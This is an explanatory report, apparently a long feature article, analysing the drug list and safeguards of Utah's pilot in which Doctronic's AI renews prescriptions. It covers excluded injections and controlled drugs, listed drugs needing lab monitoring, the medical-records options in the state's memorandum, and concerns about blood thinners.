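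Vyvanse, another common stimulant for ADHD, is in Schedule II with Adderall and Ritalin. The exclusion also covers newer drugs once the DEA schedules them. In October 2026 the DEA placed centanafadine, a new ADHD drug, in Schedule III.

The schedules include no reason for omitting the nonstimulant ADHD drugs. Schedule C leaves out atomoxetine, viloxazine, guanfacine and clonidine, none of which is a controlled substance. Guanfacine and clonidine also lower blood pressure, and the list includes dozens of other heart and blood pressure drugs. Atomoxetine carries a prominent warning about suicidal thoughts in children and teenagers, but so do the antidepressants on the list. Doctronic may have found it simpler to leave out everything prescribed mainly for ADHD, or may never have considered these drugs.

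In June Doctronic's page described ADHD medications as excluded "by design", but the pilot's list includes bupropion, which doctors sometimes prescribe for ADHD. The drug is listed for depression, anxiety and smoking cessation, and the Food and Drug Administration hasn't approved it for ADHD. The agreement doesn't specify whether the exclusion depends on the patient's condition or the drug's name. If it depends on the condition, the AI should escalate a request from a patient who says she takes bupropion for ADHD; otherwise, the AI can renew it. The risk of abuse is no reason to treat her differently from someone who takes the same tablet for depression.

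The list includes Bromfed DM, a prescription cough mixture that contains the decongestant pseudoephedrine. Illegal laboratories can turn pseudoephedrine into methamphetamine, so federal law treats it as a List I chemical, a category for ingredients used to make illegal drugs. The DEA assesses each year how much of it the country needs, much as it sets production quotas for opioids. But a List I chemical isn't a controlled substance, so the contract's exclusion doesn't apply to it.

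The mixture also contains dextromethorphan, a cough suppressant that some people, often teenagers, take in large doses to get high. It isn't federally controlled either, and drugstores sell it without a prescription. Someone who wanted either ingredient could buy it more easily at a pharmacy counter than through an AI that asks for an ID, an old label and a medical history, though the pilot's aim of choosing drugs with low abuse potential might have been a reason to leave the mixture out. It is harder to see why a patient would need the mixture renewed, since most colds clear up in well under 30 days, the shortest supply the AI can authorize.

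## Injected drugs and short courses of treatment

Most descriptions of the pilot also list injected drugs and short courses of antibiotics as excluded, although the contract mentions neither. Doctronic groups both with controlled substances as "higher-risk medications" on its program page. The label fits insulin, but amoxicillin is no more dangerous than many of the drugs the AI can renew. A better reason to exclude antibiotics is that patients who request them are seldom renewing a prescription.

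### What the injection rule removes

The rule mostly affects people with diabetes. The AI can't renew injected insulin or the weekly GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that boosts insulin release after meals, slows digestion and curbs appetite. Semaglutide, the best known, is sold as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss. Tirzepatide, sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound, also imitates a second gut hormone. The rule also excludes adalimumab (Humira) for arthritis, evolocumab (Repatha) for high cholesterol, and the epinephrine pens that people with severe allergies carry.

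Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that leaving out all injected drugs was "a conscious decision for safety's sake" and that the company had been "very conservative" with its first list. He hopes to add diabetes drugs and GLP-1s once the system has proved safe and effective. He didn't explain which danger the company had in mind or what evidence would be enough to add them, and the state hasn't published a reason for the exclusion.

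One likely concern is that patients can inject the wrong amount. A tablet contains a fixed dose, but people who take insulin usually measure it themselves, by turning a dial on a pen or filling a syringe. The strongest insulin on the market is five times as concentrated as the standard kind. Many patients also use both a fast-acting insulin and a long-acting one, and can mix them up. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration warned that some patients who drew semaglutide from vials prepared by compounding pharmacies had taken 5 to 20 times the intended dose. A photograph of the label wouldn't show the AI how a patient measures a dose, though a doctor who renews the drug without contacting the patient wouldn't know either.

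Too much insulin, or the usual amount after a skipped meal, can lower blood sugar enough to cause confusion, seizures and death. The right dose changes with weight, diet, illness and kidney function, so many prescriptions give only a daily maximum, with instructions to adjust the dose. The AI may only repeat the dose a clinician has chosen, but for these patients the label doesn't show how much they inject.

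Going without insulin is dangerous too, because a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes almost none, can become critically ill within a day or two. Utah's emergency pharmacy rule, as the May memorandum describes it, makes no exception for injected drugs. A pharmacist who has the prescription on file could therefore supply insulin that the AI can't renew.

GLP-1 drugs raise a different problem because patients start on a low dose and increase it in steps. The standard schedule for injected Wegovy starts at 0.25 milligrams a week and rises every four weeks, reaching 2.4 milligrams after 16 weeks. The starting dose mainly lets the body adjust, so a 90-day renewal at that dose would leave the patient on too little of the drug. A patient who has missed several weeks may need to go back to a lower dose, since returning to the full amount can cause severe vomiting. Patients who come to Doctronic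 because they have run out of refills are more likely than most to have missed doses.

### Whether the injection or the drug carries the risk

If the rule against injections is meant to prevent low blood sugar, it excludes GLP-1 injections while the pilot allows tablets with a higher risk. GLP-1 drugs increase insulin release mainly when blood sugar is high, so they rarely cause severe low blood sugar by themselves. Glipizide and glimepiride, two sulfonylurea tablets on the pilot's list, can push blood sugar too low because they stimulate insulin release even when blood sugar is already normal.

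The serious risks of GLP-1 drugs come from the drugs themselves rather than from injecting them. Semaglutide has been available since 2019 as a daily tablet, Rybelsus, with much the same warnings. GLP-1 drugs can inflame the pancreas and cause dehydration through vomiting, and people with a personal or family history of one rare thyroid cancer shouldn't take them. Semaglutide also stays in the body for weeks, so a patient who reacts badly can't clear it quickly.

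Rybelsus is a GLP-1 tablet, so the injection rule doesn't explain why it isn't on Schedule C. Doctronic may have had concerns about GLP-1 drugs in any form, or it may have left Rybelsus out because doctors prescribe it much less often than the injections. If the first explanation is right, adding GLP-1s, as Pavelle hopes to do, would take more than relaxing the injection rule.

The rule also excludes some drugs that don't have the problems of insulin and GLP-1s, such as epinephrine pens. Each pen delivers one preset dose, which the patient never has to increase in steps. Patients need a new pen every year or two because the drug expires, and someone who lets the prescription lapse could die of an allergic reaction. The list does include two other emergency drugs, albuterol for asthma attacks and nitroglycerin for chest pain.

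The case for excluding all injections is mainly practical. Software and pharmacists can easily tell an injection from a tablet, and the rule excludes insulin without requiring anyone to rank dozens of products by risk. A narrower rule could admit GLP-1 patients who have taken the same dose for six months without a gap, which the Surescripts record should show. The AI would still have to ask about vomiting, abdominal pain and weight, and escalate if an answer suggested a problem.

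### Listed drugs that also come as injections

Medroxyprogesterone, which Doctronic's June list shows under both its tablet and injection brands, is the clearest test of the rule. The arguments for excluding insulin and GLP-1s hardly apply to the injection, Depo-Provera. Its usual dose is 150 milligrams about every 13 weeks and doesn't rise over time. The drug doesn't cause low blood sugar, and a nurse or doctor normally injects it, so the patient has little chance to measure the dose wrongly.

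Depo-Provera has a different risk, bone thinning, which grows with time. Its label advises against using it for more than two years unless other birth control methods are unsuitable, so somebody has to keep track of when the patient started. The clinician who gives the injection can ask, while the AI would have to rely on the patient's memory and on dispensing records that may not include injections given in a clinic.

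The tablet, Provera, is a better fit for the pilot only for some patients. Doctors often prescribe it for 5 to 10 days to treat irregular bleeding or missed periods, and a second course may call for a new assessment of the cause. Renewal makes sense for some women who take estrogen for menopause and use Provera every month to protect the lining of the uterus, but the list doesn't distinguish them from patients on short courses.

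Other entries are ambiguous in the same way. Schedule C lists cyanocobalamin, a form of vitamin B12, for pernicious anemia, a condition in which the body can't properly absorb the vitamin from food. Doctors often treat the condition with monthly injections, though high-dose tablets work for many patients. Doctronic gives Kenalog as the brand name for the steroid triamcinolone, which covers both injections and skin products under that name.

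The AI can tell these products apart because it asks how the patient takes the drug, and a photographed label will usually show the form. The software could therefore block every injection without a change to Schedule C. Adding the permitted form to each entry would let patients and auditors see that injections are blocked.

### Why an antibiotic request is rarely a renewal

Suppose a five-day course of the antibiotic nitrofurantoin cured a woman's bladder infection in March. In September she feels the same burning and asks for the drug again. Her old label is genuine, her name matches, and Surescripts shows that a pharmacy dispensed the drug. She would pass every check on the prescription, but those checks can't show whether she has an infection now.

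She could instead have a sexually transmitted infection, which nitrofurantoin doesn't treat, or an infection that has reached her kidneys, where the drug works poorly. If she had asked in March, days after finishing the course, the bacteria might have been resistant, and she might have needed a different antibiotic. In either month a clinician would have to make a diagnosis and choose a treatment. The pilot doesn't let the AI start a treatment, and according to Doctronic's program page, the program doesn't make new diagnoses.

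The shortest supply the AI can renew is 30 days, which is too long for most antibiotic courses, as they last between a few days and two weeks. Unneeded antibiotics also help resistant bacteria spread, which harms people other than the patient.

Some patients take antibiotics for months, such as doxycycline for acne and rosacea, or low daily doses of nitrofurantoin to prevent repeated bladder infections. The usual wording excludes only short courses, so it would not rule out these prescriptions, but Schedule C contains no antibiotics.

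Utah has let another company's AI make new diagnoses, under tighter controls than Doctronic's. Nolla Health's pilot covers mild acne and a few skin treatments, including the antibiotic clindamycin. According to the AI office's FAQ, two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage of such pilots. The company can apply for lighter review only after physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, with no missed safety stops. Doctronic needs only one physician's approval in phase one, and its pilot agreement sets no minimum for how often physicians must agree with the AI.

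### Listed drugs for days or weeks of use

The May memorandum and Doctronic's program page call the listed drugs "maintenance medications", meaning drugs that people take continuously for a lasting condition. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in January as a service for patients with chronic conditions, and according to the FAQ, the state's refill pilots are limited to "maintenance refills for stable, existing prescriptions". The agreement contains no such limit, and several drugs on Schedule C are for much shorter use.

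| Drug | Main use | Time limit on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Phenazopyridine | Pain from a urinary infection | 2 days when taken with an antibiotic |
| Ketorolac tablets | Severe short-term pain | 5 days, including any injected ketorolac |
| Cyclobenzaprine | Muscle spasm | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Metoclopramide | Slow stomach emptying, acid reflux | 12 weeks |
| Benzonatate | Cough | None |
| Methylprednisolone dose pack | Flare-ups of inflammation | No fixed limit, but the pack lasts 6 days |

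Ketorolac's inclusion is the hardest to defend. The drug is a strong relative of ibuprofen that can cause stomach bleeding and kidney failure. Its label limits treatment to five days and allows the tablets only to continue treatment that began with an injection or infusion. Even a 30-day supply is six times that limit, and a patient who still needs ketorolac after five days needs another treatment or a new examination. Doctronic lists the drug under pain and inflammation with the brand name Toradol, so the entry doesn't appear to mean ketorolac eye drops, which are safer.

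Phenazopyridine numbs the urinary tract but doesn't cure an infection. A woman who can't renew her nitrofurantoin could ask the AI for phenazopyridine, which might relieve the burning while the infection spread. Schedule C gives its only use as "inflammation", so someone reading the list wouldn't see the problem. Anyone can buy low-dose phenazopyridine at a drugstore, which makes access through the AI less worrying but also less useful.

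Metoclopramide is closer to a maintenance drug. People with diabetes can develop gastroparesis, in which the stomach empties too slowly, and some take metoclopramide for months because there are few alternatives. The longer they take it, the greater their risk of tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that causes twitching of the face, tongue or limbs and can be permanent. A single 90-day renewal exceeds the 12-week limit, even without counting the patient's earlier supply.

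The AI could check part of this risk through Surescripts, which shows when pharmacies dispensed the drug. It is less able to spot the movements, because patients don't always notice them and, as the May memorandum notes, a text conversation can't reproduce a clinician's observation of the patient. A doctor may still decide that the benefit justifies treatment beyond 12 weeks, but that decision requires an examination or at least a video call.

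Benzonatate has no time limit, and some people with a lasting cough take it for months. A cough that lasts that long needs an explanation, and lisinopril and related drugs commonly cause coughing. A patient who renews both lisinopril and benzonatate could be taking benzonatate to treat a side effect of lisinopril. The AI asks about side effects and other medicines, so it has a fair chance of catching this. Stray capsules are also dangerous to young children, some of whom have died after swallowing benzonatate.

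These drugs are probably on the list because Doctronic focused on commonly prescribed drugs, and a count of prescriptions doesn't distinguish a week's treatment from a lifelong one. The AI may not renew them freely, since the agreement caps renewals. The cap for ketorolac should be zero, but Doctronic hasn't published its caps, and a drug that the AI should never renew doesn't belong on the list.

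### Steroid tapers and long-term prednisone

Prednisone and methylprednisolone are corticosteroids, which suppress inflammation. Doctors prescribe them both as short courses and as maintenance drugs taken for years. A common methylprednisolone pack contains 21 tablets, taken as a taper of six on the first day and one fewer each day after that. Renewing the pack "at the same dose" would mean starting again at six tablets, and a patient who needs another pack probably has a condition, such as asthma or arthritis, that is out of control.

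After weeks on prednisone, the body makes less of its own cortisol, a hormone it needs to cope with illness and injury. Stopping suddenly can then cause dangerously low blood pressure, so a missed renewal may do more immediate harm than an unnecessary one. But long-term use can also raise blood sugar and weaken bones, so someone has to check regularly whether the patient could manage on a lower dose.

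The May memorandum proposed separate rules for short tapers and long-term prednisone. Doctronic's system would never renew a short taper autonomously, and each course would need its own active prescription. Patients on long-term prednisone would have to see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that. The physician would have to document the risks to blood sugar and bone density and the risk that the body had stopped making enough cortisol.

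The proposal doesn't specify whether day 60 counts from the first AI renewal or from the start of treatment. It also sets no shorter limit on the first supply, so a patient who received 90 days of prednisone could skip the visit and still have a month of tablets left. The visit schedule names only prednisone, although the list also includes prednisolone and dexamethasone, which carry the same risks over long use. Hydrocortisone is also on the list, partly for people whose adrenal glands don't make enough cortisol. The proposal doesn't mention these patients, who may need the drug for life.

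No published document confirms that Utah adopted these rules. The FAQ's list of contract changes includes the memorandum's proposal on flecainide but nothing about steroids. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board include "clarification of process on certain drugs" among the changes to the pilot but don't name the drugs. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that on June 18 Boyd described updates to the pilots, but they don't mention steroids either.

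The office could have imposed the rules without changing the contract, because the agreement requires Doctronic to follow any other safeguards the office prescribes. The memorandum called only for documentation that the company had put these safeguards in place. The steroid rules may therefore already apply. If they do, a patient on long-term prednisone might first learn of them when the AI asks her to book a visit.

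## Drugs that need regular laboratory tests

The visits the AI office proposed for patients on long-term prednisone would let a physician check for harm that patients can't feel, such as thinning bones. Patients on many other drugs need similar checks, mostly blood tests. Laboratory monitoring means repeating these tests for as long as a patient takes the drug, to keep treatment safe or set the right dose.

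Monitoring matters most for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, whose effective and harmful doses are close together. Even if the dose stays the same, a new medicine, a stomach illness or worsening kidney function can change the amount of such a drug in the blood enough to poison the patient or make the treatment fail. The pilot's rule that the AI may only repeat a clinician's dose does not protect against this.

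### What the tests catch

The right dose of warfarin, an older blood thinner, can change because antibiotics, alcohol, liver disease and the vitamin K in leafy vegetables all alter the drug's effect. Patients so have a blood test called the INR, which measures how slowly their blood clots. A normal result is about 1, but most people on warfarin aim for 2 to 3. A clot may cause a stroke if the result is below that range, and the patient may bleed into the brain if it is far above. Even patients with steady results need a test at least every 12 weeks, and doctors often adjust the dose afterward.

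Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, has a similarly small margin between effective and toxic levels. Doctors commonly aim for 0.6 to 1.2 millimoles per liter of blood, and poisoning can begin at about 1.5. The kidneys remove lithium, so dehydration or kidney disease can raise the level. Digoxin, a heart drug, also builds up when the kidneys weaken. Doctors check potassium as well as digoxin, because low potassium can make an ordinary digoxin level toxic.

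People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week. It can injure the liver or stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells, and doctors use blood tests mostly to check for this damage. Stable patients usually have them about every three months. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, can also harm the liver. Phenytoin, another epilepsy drug, is hard to dose because the body can clear only a limited amount at a time. Beyond that limit, a small increase in the dose can sharply raise the blood level and leave the patient confused and unsteady.

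Schedule C contains none of these drugs, but neither the state nor Doctronic has published reasons for leaving out each one. The need for tests plausibly explains the omission of warfarin and lithium, but not of levetiracetam and lamotrigine, epilepsy drugs that most patients can take without routine blood tests. Doctronic may have left out epilepsy drugs as a group because a mistake could cause a seizure.

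Patients who take these drugs can still use the pilot to renew their other prescriptions. A patient on lithium could ask the AI to renew ibuprofen, lisinopril or hydrochlorothiazide, all of which can raise lithium levels. A patient on digoxin could ask for furosemide, which lowers potassium. The AI asks about all other medicines and checks for interactions, so it should detect these combinations, but it wouldn't be able to tell whether the patient had had a recent blood test.

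### Listed drugs that need tests

The list appears to include "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring," although the May memorandum says it excludes them. Medical Economics gave high blood pressure, diabetes and thyroid disease as examples of conditions the pilot covers. Standard care for all three involves regular blood tests, and the most common drugs for them are on the list.

The table lists typical testing intervals for patients on a stable dose, based on American specialist guidelines and the drugs' labels. Doctors test more often after starting a drug or changing its dose, and in patients whose kidneys are already weak.

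| Listed drug | Main use | What doctors check | Usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levothyroxine | Underactive thyroid | Thyroid function | 6–12 months |
| Metformin | Type 2 diabetes | Kidney function | At least yearly |
| Lisinopril, losartan | High blood pressure | Potassium, kidney function | At least yearly |
| Spironolactone | Heart failure | Potassium, kidney function | About 6 months |
| Hydroxychloroquine | Lupus, rheumatoid arthritis | Retina | Yearly after 5 years of use, sooner for patients at high risk |
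| Calcitriol | Low calcium, often from kidney disease | Calcium | Monthly |

Levothyroxine's place on the list is the clearest conflict with the state's description. The drug replaces missing thyroid hormone, and the usual test measures TSH, a pituitary hormone that rises when the body has too little thyroid hormone and falls when it has too much. Over time, too much thyroid hormone can thin the bones and cause an irregular heartbeat. The Food and Drug Administration treats levothyroxine as a drug with a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that its dose leaves little room for error. It should therefore be off the list even if the state's exclusion of "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring" covered only drugs of that kind.

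Metformin builds up in the body when the kidneys fail and can, in rare cases, cause a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product, and report it as an eGFR. A healthy young adult usually has an eGFR above 90, and under its label, metformin should not be used below 30.

Nineteen entries in Doctronic's heart and blood pressure category call for checks of potassium and kidney function, including lisinopril, losartan, spironolactone, furosemide and several combination tablets. Doctors often prescribe potassium supplements with furosemide to replace what patients lose in their urine, but Schedule C doesn't include any. A patient could renew furosemide through the AI and then run out of the potassium they need to take it safely.

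Patients taking hydroxychloroquine need eye examinations, which aren't laboratory tests, so the state's wording may not cover the drug. Hydroxychloroquine can permanently damage the retina before the patient notices any change in vision. The risk is low in the first years at a normal dose but rises to roughly one in five after 20 years. An eye doctor often holds the results, so even the prescribing doctor's records may not include them.

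Doctronic's page lists calcitriol under vitamins and supplements, so it is easy to overlook. It is an active form of vitamin D that can raise blood calcium enough to cause confusion and kidney damage. Its label calls for monthly calcium tests even after the dose is settled, which is more often than a stable patient on warfarin may need an INR test.

The AI office may have meant "routine" to cover only drugs that need very frequent tests or tests that directly set the dose. Its FAQ says more loosely that "higher-risk categories needing continuous monitoring" have stayed outside the pilots. That claim is easier to defend, because a yearly blood test is hardly continuous monitoring. A patient who renews lisinopril for 90 days at a time makes about four requests a year, and no new test is due at most of them, but someone still has to notice when one is due.

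### One patient on lisinopril and spironolactone

A hypothetical 71-year-old man with heart failure takes both drugs. At his last blood test, ten months ago, his eGFR was 62 and his potassium was 4.6, within the normal range of about 3.5 to 5.0. Since then his eGFR has fallen to 35 and his potassium has risen to 5.8, but nobody has measured either. He feels slightly tired and assumes his heart is the cause.

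Lisinopril and spironolactone both make the kidneys retain potassium, and weaker kidneys remove less of it. Very high potassium can stop the heart, sometimes without much warning. The combination is still standard treatment for many people with heart failure because it helps them live longer. Its risks became clearer after a successful trial in 1999 led more doctors to prescribe spironolactone. David Juurlink and colleagues reported in 2004 that hospital admissions for high potassium among Ontario heart failure patients taking drugs like lisinopril rose from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11 per 1,000 in 2001.

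The man's Surescripts record, which lists what pharmacies have dispensed to him, would show both drugs, their doses and whether he collected them on time. It might also show a recent prescription for naproxen, which can strain the kidneys. It wouldn't reliably show his blood tests or the ibuprofen he buys at a supermarket. He would look to the AI like a reliable patient on a long-established treatment.

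The agreement requires the AI to ask about "completion of appropriate surveillance laboratory tests", so it should ask whether he has had his blood checked. He might truthfully answer yes, thinking of the test ten months ago or a more recent cholesterol test. The agreement sets no limit on how old a test may be and doesn't require the AI to ask for its date or result. Questions about salt substitutes (many of which contain potassium), painkillers and vomiting could also reveal more, but none of his answers would give his potassium level.

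Drug databases warn about this pair, so the interaction check could help. Medical Economics reported that the AI must escalate to a physician when it detects a potential interaction. If the software applies that rule strictly, every patient who takes both drugs will go to a physician. If it makes an exception for common combinations, the decision depends on what the man remembers.

A full medical record would show that his last test was ten months ago and that he is overdue, but not a decline that nobody has measured. If a hospital had tested him last month, the record might contain the new results and an instruction to stop spironolactone. Otherwise, he needs a blood test, and access to his record would help only if someone noticed he was overdue and arranged one.

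The physician who reviews his renewal in phase one has the same problem, because the agreement doesn't give the reviewer any records that the AI lacks. A careful physician could still ask for the date of the last test and refuse to approve the renewal without it. If both the AI and the reviewer overlooked the missing test, the pilot would record that they agreed, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

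The pilot's limit on repeat renewals gives physicians another chance to catch the problem. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) assured the medical board that a physician must evaluate patients "at regular intervals", in person or by telehealth. A physician on a video call can order a blood test. But the response doesn't specify the intervals, and a yearly visit would be too infrequent for a drug that needs a potassium test every six months.

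### The argument over medical records

Critics of the pilot objected that Doctronic doesn't have access to patients' full medical records. The AI office wrote the May memorandum largely to decide whether to require it. Its main argument against a strict requirement has three steps:

1. A full record helps most in the treatment of chronic disease.
2. The list already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most.
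3. Requiring a full record would therefore add little safety.

The office makes a good case for the claim about chronic disease. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and measure blood pressure on the spot, which partly makes up for a missing record. Whether a long-term drug is still suitable depends more on how kidney function, blood pressure or mood has changed since the last visit. The office conceded that neither a pharmacy record nor a single conversation with an AI reliably captures these changes, and that the pilot covers this kind of treatment.

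The claim about the list is much weaker, because it conflicts with examples the office gives earlier in the memorandum. To show why laboratory results matter, the office cites creatinine tests for metformin and for blood pressure drugs that the kidneys remove, liver tests for statins and some epilepsy drugs, and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) for diabetes treatment. It also mentions cholesterol, electrolyte and thyroid tests. All of these examples except the epilepsy drugs apply to drugs on the list.

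The kidney and potassium tests matter more than the other examples because they can show that a drug has become dangerous at its current dose, as they would for the man on spironolactone. HbA1c mainly shows whether a diabetes drug is working well enough. The Food and Drug Administration dropped its advice on routine liver tests for statins in 2012, because serious liver injury is rare and the tests did little to predict it.

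Warfarin and lithium are probably riskier for each patient than any drug left on the list, so the office could argue that removing them did the most good. But the remaining risk may not be small, because lisinopril, metformin and levothyroxine are among the most widely prescribed drugs in the country. The same small chance of missing a problem would affect many more people with these drugs than with lithium.

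The memorandum also compares the pilot with ordinary care. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of renewal requests without looking closely at recent results, and telehealth doctors often have no earlier records at all. The office argued that a strict requirement would hold Doctronic to a standard that several ordinary services don't meet. It acknowledged that there are few precise national figures on how carefully clinicians review renewals. Many clinics have staff check the date of the last test before they renew certain drugs. If the test is overdue, a doctor can approve a 30-day supply and order one. The agreement lets the AI approve a 30-day supply but doesn't mention ordering tests.

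The office considered three options:

- **Option A** would allow an AI renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free video appointment on the first or second visit. Doctronic would then start its own record for the patient.
- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend the same steps but let patients decline them. The company would record their reasons, such as privacy concerns or not having a previous doctor.
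- **Option C** would leave the pilot unchanged.

The office recommended Option B because it worried that Option A would shut out people who most need another way to renew prescriptions. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider; national estimates in the memorandum range from 9.7% to about 25%. A rule that blocks renewals could also cause harm, since another estimate the office cited links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

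Those figures overstate how much Option A would restrict access, because patients without a regular doctor could still qualify by taking the free video appointment. Some would decline or struggle to find time, but the memorandum doesn't estimate how many. Option A might also improve safety less than critics hoped, because a patient who chose the appointment would have no test results in their new Doctronic record unless the physician ordered tests or obtained earlier results.

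Option B would show why patients don't connect their records, which could help Utah fix the obstacles. But it leaves the choice to patients, who may not know that connecting their records matters more for some drugs than for others. Someone who takes only cetirizine for hay fever loses almost nothing by declining, while the man on lisinopril and spironolactone could lose the best chance that someone will notice his overdue test.

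Separate rules for each drug would fit these differences better. Doctronic could require a potassium test from the past six months for spironolactone and nothing extra for cetirizine. For levothyroxine, an overdue test would justify a short renewal and a reminder, since refusing to renew it would probably do more harm than continuing it for another month. This approach isn't among the memorandum's three options, but a later part includes proposed rules of this kind for a few drugs, including chlorthalidone.

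### The chlorthalidone proposal

Patients who take the diuretic chlorthalidone for high blood pressure lose potassium as well as salt and water, and their sodium can fall too low. Low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, and low sodium can cause confusion and falls, especially in older people. Board members' concerns about the list also covered diuretics, which the AI office grouped with steroids as drugs that carry risks when medical records are incomplete.

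The office proposed two conditions in the May memorandum. Doctronic would need a basic metabolic panel on file "within 30 days of the first refill". This common blood test covers sodium, potassium and kidney function. The patient would also have to see a physician at day 90 to recheck electrolytes and blood pressure.

The 30-day condition could mean that the patient must be tested within the 30 days before the renewal or within the 30 days after it. Testing beforehand would give the AI a recent result to use in its decision. If testing can come afterward, the AI could send a 90-day supply to the pharmacy without a recent result, and the proposal doesn't explain what would happen if the result never arrived. The same memorandum limits the first supply of apixaban and two other blood thinners to 30 days and requires current laboratory results before release, but it sets neither condition for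 chlorthalidone.

Either reading would partly undo the choice that Option B gives patients. A patient on chlorthalidone could still decline to connect her medical record, but Doctronic would have to get the test result some other way. The proposal also contradicts the memorandum's claim about the list, because it would keep chlorthalidone on the list but require a laboratory test to renew it.

Chlorthalidone is the only diuretic with such a rule, and it is hard to see why. Hydrochlorothiazide works in much the same way, and furosemide and torsemide also lower potassium. In the Diuretic Comparison Project, a trial of more than 13,000 older American veterans published in 2022, low potassium occurred in 6.0% of patients assigned to chlorthalidone and 4.4% of those assigned to hydrochlorothiazide. The difference is real but too small to justify requiring a blood test for only one of them. Spironolactone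 has no such rule either, although it can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The office may simply have responded to the drugs that board members had named.

Published documents don't show which of these conditions took effect. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board list "Improved EHR [electronic health record] and continuity of care requirements" among the pilot's changes, but don't describe the new requirements. This suggests that the office adopted some version of Option B. As of October, the office's FAQ doesn't list a condition on medical records or on chlorthalidone among the changes to the contract. As with the steroid rules, the office may have imposed these conditions without amending the contract.

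## Drugs that can cause severe harm if a change is missed

Besides the proposals on prednisone and chlorthalidone, the May memorandum included proposed conditions for blood thinners and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. Even rare mistakes with these drugs matter, because missing one change in a patient's health can lead to a stroke, a major bleed or sudden death.

Expected harm is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the damage it does, and the rate at which physicians agree with the AI reflects only the chance. Suppose the AI wrongly renewed 1 in 100 prescriptions for the allergy tablet cetirizine and 1 in 1,000 for the blood thinner apixaban. Mistakes would be a tenth as common with apixaban, but one could cause bleeding in the brain, while the cetirizine patients would mostly be a little drowsy.

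The AI office takes severity into account through a rule in its FAQ that "the evidence we require rises with the risk", where risk includes how hard the harm is to undo. The office applies this rule to whole uses of AI, such as emergency care, and has published no scale for ranking drugs. Its threshold for leaving phase one is the same for blood thinners as for vitamins, at 250 prescriptions.

### Which drugs put people in the hospital

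The best American figures on drug harm come from a surveillance system that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs with two other federal agencies. Trained staff review records of emergency visits at about 60 hospitals, chosen to represent the country, and identify those the treating doctor blamed on a drug. Researchers use these counts to estimate national totals.

In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2011, Daniel Budnitz and colleagues used the system's data from 2007 to 2009 to estimate that harmful drug effects led to 99,628 emergency hospital admissions a year among people aged 65 and over. The drugs in the first four rows of the table account for two-thirds of these admissions. The shares overlap slightly because some patients took more than one of the drugs.

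| Drug or class | Share of admissions | Can the AI renew it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 33.3% | No |
| Insulin | 13.9% | No |
| Antiplatelet drugs | 13.3% | Yes: aspirin, clopidogrel, ticagrelor |
| Diabetes tablets | 10.7% | Yes, including glipizide and glimepiride |
| Opioid painkillers | 4.8% | No |

Nearly two-thirds of the admissions were for what the researchers called unintentional overdoses, which included patients who took too much and patients whose bodies had stopped clearing a normal dose properly. Common drugs caused more admissions than those that a national quality measure then labeled high-risk for older people, which accounted for only 1.2%.

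Later studies found a similar pattern. Nadine Shehab and colleagues analyzed 42,585 emergency visits by people of all ages in 2013 and 2014. Anticoagulants, the group that includes warfarin and apixaban, were involved in 17.6% of visits, antibiotics in 16.1% and diabetes drugs in 13.3%. Among people aged 65 and over, anticoagulants, diabetes drugs and opioids together accounted for 59.9% of visits. Using data from 2017 to 2019, Budnitz and colleagues estimated that normal use of anticoagulants sent about 4.5 in every 1,000 older Americans to an emergency department each year, compared with 1.8 for diabetes drugs.

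The pilot therefore leaves out warfarin, insulin and opioids, the drugs behind about half of the admissions in the 2011 study. Other limits can explain these omissions, because warfarin needs frequent blood tests, patients inject insulin, and opioids are controlled substances. None of those limits excludes apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel, glipizide or glimepiride.

The figures don't measure each drug's risk to an individual patient, because a common drug will cause more admissions than a rare one. Warfarin's share also dates from a time when American patients had few alternatives to it. In ARISTOTLE, a trial of 18,201 people with an irregular heartbeat, 2.1% of patients on apixaban had a major bleed each year, compared with 3.1% on warfarin, and bleeding inside the skull was less than half as common with apixaban. This supports listing apixaban and leaving out warfarin, but apixaban's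 2% yearly risk of a major bleed is still far higher than cetirizine's risk of serious harm.

The surveillance system also doesn't count patients who fell ill because they ran out of a drug. Someone who had a stroke after missing a week of apixaban wouldn't appear in these figures, so the figures can't show whether refusing a renewal out of caution is safer than granting it.

### How blood thinners become dangerous between visits

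The list includes five blood thinners of two types. Apixaban and rivaroxaban are anticoagulants, which slow the chemical reactions that form a clot. Doctors prescribe them for clots in the legs or lungs and for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. Aspirin, clopidogrel and ticagrelor are antiplatelet drugs, which stop cell fragments called platelets from clumping together. Many people take them after a heart attack or after a doctor opens a narrowed artery with a small metal tube called a stent.

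All five drugs make bleeding harder to stop, so one that a patient has taken safely for years can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. Ulcers often cause no pain. A patient who notices discomfort may mistake it for heartburn and treat it with omeprazole, which is also on the list. Omeprazole can help an ulcer heal, but it makes clopidogrel less effective, and the Food and Drug Administration advises against combining the two. Doctronic's interaction check should catch the combination if the patient mentions the omeprazole or a pharmacy has dispensed it.

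Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the Utah Medical Licensing Board, cited ulcers when he objected, speaking for himself, to blood thinners on the list. According to Perrone, Smith often finds after six months that a patient's medical history or situation has changed. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," he said. In an April letter, 11 of the board's 14 members, including Smith, had called for the pilot's suspension, arguing more broadly that every refill requires a fresh check for side effects, contraindications and new interactions. The board ratified the letter in May.

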